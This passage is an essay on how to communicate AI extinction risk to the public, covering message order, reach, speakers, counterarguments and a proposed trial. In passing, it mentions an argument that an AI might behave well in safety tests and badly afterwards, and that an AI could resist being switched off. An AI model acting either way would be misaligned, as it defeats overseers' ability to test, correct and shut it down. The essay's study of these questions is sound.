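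Disagreement between experts can also make the one with the more surprising claim less credible. Suppose a listener in Bovens and Hartmann's model thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. She gives each of two researchers a 50% chance of being reliable, and assumes an unreliable one would answer at random. The first researcher says that AI will cause extinction, and the second says that it will not. The two statements cancel out, so her belief stays at 5%, but her trust in the first researcher falls to 3% and her trust in the second rises to 63%. If she had started with a 50% belief in extinction, she would have ended up trusting them equally. When two experts disagree, each may therefore seem credible mainly to people who already leaned toward that expert's view.

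The model makes the disagreement more extreme than it usually is. Few researchers are certain of either outcome, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who echoed Coxon's warning, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two guests who put it at 1% and 20% will sound like opponents on air, with one calling the other an alarmist. Yet most people would find either number unacceptable as the chance of an aeroplane crashing. A host who asked each guest for a number would better show listeners how far apart they are.

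## Choices in public communication about AI risk

Anyone who explains AI risk to the public has to decide what to say first, how much to explain, who should say it and whether to mention opposing arguments. Campaigners disagree about all four, and they argue mostly from experience because few experiments have tested these choices directly.

### Extinction or present harms first

Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, thinks people who fear extinction from AI are too timid about saying so. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The most they dared to say was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that AI might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years.

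Soares argues that a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief invites listeners to treat it as shameful. He also thinks that people notice when a speaker talks about a smaller danger because it sounds more respectable. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he puts it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and which the governor vetoed. One of its drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed, but Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary industry regulation, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both views.

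Soares's main evidence is the praise his book received before publication. He recalls approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and few celebrities replied when he emailed them without an introduction. Those who praised the book had seen a long argument, so their reaction is weak evidence of how people would respond to one blunt sentence on the news. A critic in the comments attributed officials' new openness almost entirely to the progress of AI itself. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in 2023.

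Trippenbach and colleagues expect AI companies to get their way in Washington unless many voters press for regulation. When they tested messages, those about jobs and children moved people most and those about extinction least, so they would begin with harms people already recognise. A scandal about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to laws requiring independent audits and pre-release safety tests, and regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how worries about air quality and biodiversity merged into a single environmental cause. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

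Others doubt that the second step would follow. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites the researcher Anton Leicht, who expects a broad movement to oversimplify the issue and promote misguided policies. An organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, tried to recruit people through other concerns and gave up. The managers of a Facebook group with about 80,000 members opposed to AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material, and nobody responded. However, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all white.

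Recent events suggest that warnings of extinction can interest people, even if extinction seems abstract. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* reports that Coxon's resignation and his predictions of extinction drew far more attention than the attack on Hugging Face had. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter, consider such warnings sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety. They attribute the difference in attention partly to extinction being "visceral", whereas hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Attention to these warnings doesn't necessarily make AI a priority for the public, however, and they also cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of people name AI or computer technology as the most important problem.

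The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they want different things from different people. Soares wants officials and other influential people to accept the claim, and judges success by what they say to him. Trippenbach and colleagues want voters to act, and measured which messages people said would make them act. Neither randomly assigned people to hear about extinction before or after present harms, so their evidence doesn't show which order works better, which a campaigner would need to know.

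Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that mentioning extinction does not seem to make people forget other problems. A speaker who worries about both can therefore say so at the start. If the speaker hides the larger worry until later, listeners who find out may suspect that the speaker says whatever suits the audience.

### Wide reach or fuller explanation

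ControlAI, a group that campaigns about extinction risk, has struggled to build its own audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on its YouTube channel received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another YouTube creator received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

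The best-known argument against pursuing such numbers comes from effective altruism. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) defines fidelity as how accurately a medium conveys an idea. Fidelity depends on how many ideas the medium can convey, how much detail it allows, whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust the message after feedback. A long conversation does well by these criteria, while a political argument on Twitter fails all four.

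Vaughan's example is "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The philosophers who promoted it had written at length about complications, such as who would otherwise have done the job. One newspaper reduced their argument to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement's ideas, then turned away from the mass media towards books, podcasts and meetings.

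Behind this choice is a simple model. As Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* explains, people differ in how much they know about a set of ideas and in how favourably they see them. A crude headline may make people aware of an idea without making them like it, and so lose some who would have welcomed a fuller version. Suppose a video reaches 1.6 million people, wins over 0.5% of them and puts off 0.2% whom a better explanation would have convinced later. The net gain is

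1,600,000 × (0.005 − 0.002) = 4,800

which is far more than the 40 people a speaker would win by convincing a fifth of an audience of 200. If the video instead put off 0.7%, it would cost the cause 3,200 people.

A large audience multiplies both the harm and the benefit, so whether to use popular media depends on which is larger. Vaughan gives examples but no measurements, and nobody has directly tested whether hearing a weak version of an idea first makes people reject a stronger one. Staying away from popular media also does not keep the idea out of them, because other people will describe it there, often less accurately.

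The evidence that a brief explanation helps is weak too. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI risk. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey, and 79% said the text had made them more concerned. But the study had no comparison group, and 20 participants were friends and relatives. The question also offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", which may have suggested the expected answer. A story about people gradually losing control of AI did best, though the four texts did not differ significantly.

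If a short message works mainly by making the claim familiar, showing it once will have little lasting effect. In the registered report on repetition, most of the gain had disappeared after a month. A short video is more useful if it leads some viewers to a longer explanation. But a long format helps only if people pay attention, and someone who listens to a podcast while washing dishes may take in little more than they would from a headline.

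### One prominent speaker or several

Coxon's resignation shows how much one person can influence the debate. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) credits him with intensifying it and prompting the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. A single speaker gives journalists a story, and an audience that keeps hearing the same name may more easily remember who made the claim. In the experiments on credibility, frequent reminders of a trusted source helped preserve its influence.

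If a campaign has only one speaker, acceptance of its claim depends on that person's reputation. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that people who speak out against AI companies can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it adds that this does not invalidate their warnings. Suppose each speaker has a 10% chance of losing the public's trust, independently of the others. With three speakers instead of one, the chance that at least one loses that trust rises from 10% to 27%, but the chance that all of them do falls from 10% to 0.1%.

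Several speakers provide more evidence if they reached their views independently. Supporters backed Coxon so quickly and unanimously that some people took it for a coordinated campaign, although AI as Normal Technology doubts that it was. Speakers who use the same phrases on the same day can therefore seem like one source even if they are independent. If several video creators were paid to deliver the same script, viewers would be right to suspect coordination. Independence is easier to recognise when speakers from different professions explain in their own words what convinced them and say where they disagree.

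No experiment has compared the effect of one speaker with that of several when the claim is about extinction from AI. The studies of economic forecasts suggest that many listeners would not notice whether the speakers were independent or repeating one another unless somebody pointed it out.

### Mentioning the other side

In the most relevant experiment on counterarguments, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis (1953) played students a radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. One version gave only supporting arguments, while the other also discussed opposing ones. A week later, some students heard a programme that argued the opposite.

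The two versions worked about equally well among students who did not hear the second programme. Among those who did, the net share who had moved towards the original forecast was 61% if they had heard both sides and 2% if they had heard only one. Like the claim about AI, the original forecast concerned a dangerous technology, and listeners could not check it. Someone who hears that AI could cause extinction will probably also hear a rebuttal, so the result favours discussing objections early.

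In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe pooled studies of one-sided and two-sided messages. He found that messages that refuted opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones, while messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them tended to be slightly less persuasive. A speaker who has no good answer to an objection therefore has an incentive to leave it out, which conflicts with being honest.

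Wilson found two objections especially common in conversations with friends and family. One was that people have always feared new technology and survived it. Wilson answered that no law of nature guarantees survival, and that nuclear weapons became less dangerous partly because people worried about them. The other was that a machine has no desires and so no reason to harm anyone. Explaining instrumental convergence helped here, since a system needs no malice to resist being switched off. These are anecdotes, and the friends and family may have seemed persuaded out of politeness.

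A speaker can also invite objections. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with Soares's advice to present the danger as obvious. He argued that a listener who doesn't find a claim obvious may feel foolish for doubting it or decide that the speaker is an ideologue. He prefers to say which points he expects people to accept easily and which he doesn't. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what listeners believe and should not call anything obvious unless they think it is.

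### A trial of first exposure and speaker

One experiment could test the effects of hearing a weak version of an argument first and of who delivers it. Researchers would choose an argument about AI risk that few people have heard, such as one about why a system might behave well during safety tests and badly afterwards. The same woman would record a strong version that explains every step and a weak version that leaves some out.

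In the first session, each participant would hear one version, chosen at random. Half would learn that the speaker is a university researcher, and half that a campaign group pays her as an adviser. The researchers could avoid lying to anyone by finding a speaker who is both. Two weeks later, all participants would hear a different speaker explain the argument in full, then rate from 0 to 100 how likely its conclusion is to be true.

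This gives four groups. By the formula used for the trial proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between any two of them, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, takes about 393 people in each. The total depends on which question the researchers most want to answer:

| Question | People per group | Total in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Do two particular groups differ? | 393 | 1,572 |
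| Does the weak version have a different effect from the strong one, averaged over both descriptions? | 197 | 788 |
| Does the speaker's description change the difference between versions by 0.2? | about 785 | about 3,140 |

A fifth group should hear the same woman talk about something else in the first session, to test whether hearing a weak version is worse than hearing none. Five groups of 393 make 1,965 people. If one in five fails to return for the second session, the researchers must start with 492 per group, or 2,460 in all. They should also check whether more people drop out after the weak version, since the people it put off most may be the least likely to return.

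This is larger than some tests that campaigners have planned, but still feasible. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for message tests in Britain and the United States, with eight conditions in each country. If 1,600 was the total, each condition would have 100 people, enough to detect only differences of about 0.40 or more. If it was the number in each country, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.28. At the same cost per person, the first session of the five-group trial would cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000.

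### Methods that work for false claims too

A campaigner who promotes a claim by repeating it often and finding impressive people to endorse it could promote a false claim the same way. Suppose a listener hears equal numbers of true and false claims and initially accepts half of each. If repetition raises both shares to 64%, she believes more claims than before, but half of them are still false. If she instead hears reasons she can check, and these raise her acceptance of true claims to 70% and lower her acceptance of false ones to 40%, then 70 in every 110 claims she believes, or 64%, are true.

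The objection applies less strongly to status than to repetition, because relevant expertise is some evidence that a speaker is right. But a campaigner can cite experts selectively. Soares suggests asking sceptics what they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers do not. Some eminent researchers reject his view, so a fair speaker would mention them too. Soares replies that disagreement in the field is itself worrying because it suggests that researchers are building something they do not understand. Listeners can examine that argument themselves rather than mainly defer to famous people.

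One answer to the objection is for speakers to disclose who pays them and how sure they are. In a sponsored video, they can name the sponsor at the start, before viewers judge the argument. Big Technology complains that percentages make guesses about extinction look like mathematics. Speakers could address this by calling their figure a personal judgment and explaining how they reached it. Leaving the number out would not be more honest, since "a serious risk" could mean 1% to one listener and 50% to another.

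Disclosing an influence does not remove it. In the coin-jar experiment, participants who knew about an adviser's motive still made too little allowance for it, and general warnings that some statements would be false did not reliably stop repeated statements from seeming truer. Telling people about a persuasion technique is fairer than hiding it, but the technique may still work nearly as well.

Vivid examples raise the same difficulty. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They say that stories of present harms can raise concern about AI however common those harms are, and acknowledge that a story about one teenager's death may make such deaths seem more frequent than they are. A campaigner could tell the story and also say how often such cases occur, or that nobody knows.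 That might make the story less effective, but only because it would keep the audience from overestimating how common such cases are.

Soares proposes a test that would rule out some of these methods. He asks whether a speaker has plainly said what the main problem is and how bad they think it is, which he distinguishes from causing as much concern as possible. The test excludes exaggeration and evasion, but a sincere speaker who is wrong would pass it.

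Campaigners can give reasons that people can check, which offers some protection against sincere mistakes. But a lay listener can't check every step of an argument about AI, and a persuasive argument may still be unsound. Campaigners can also publish short-term predictions so that listeners can check their track record. If the predictions turn out wrong, listeners have a reason to trust the campaigners less, however often they have heard the warning and whoever gave it.
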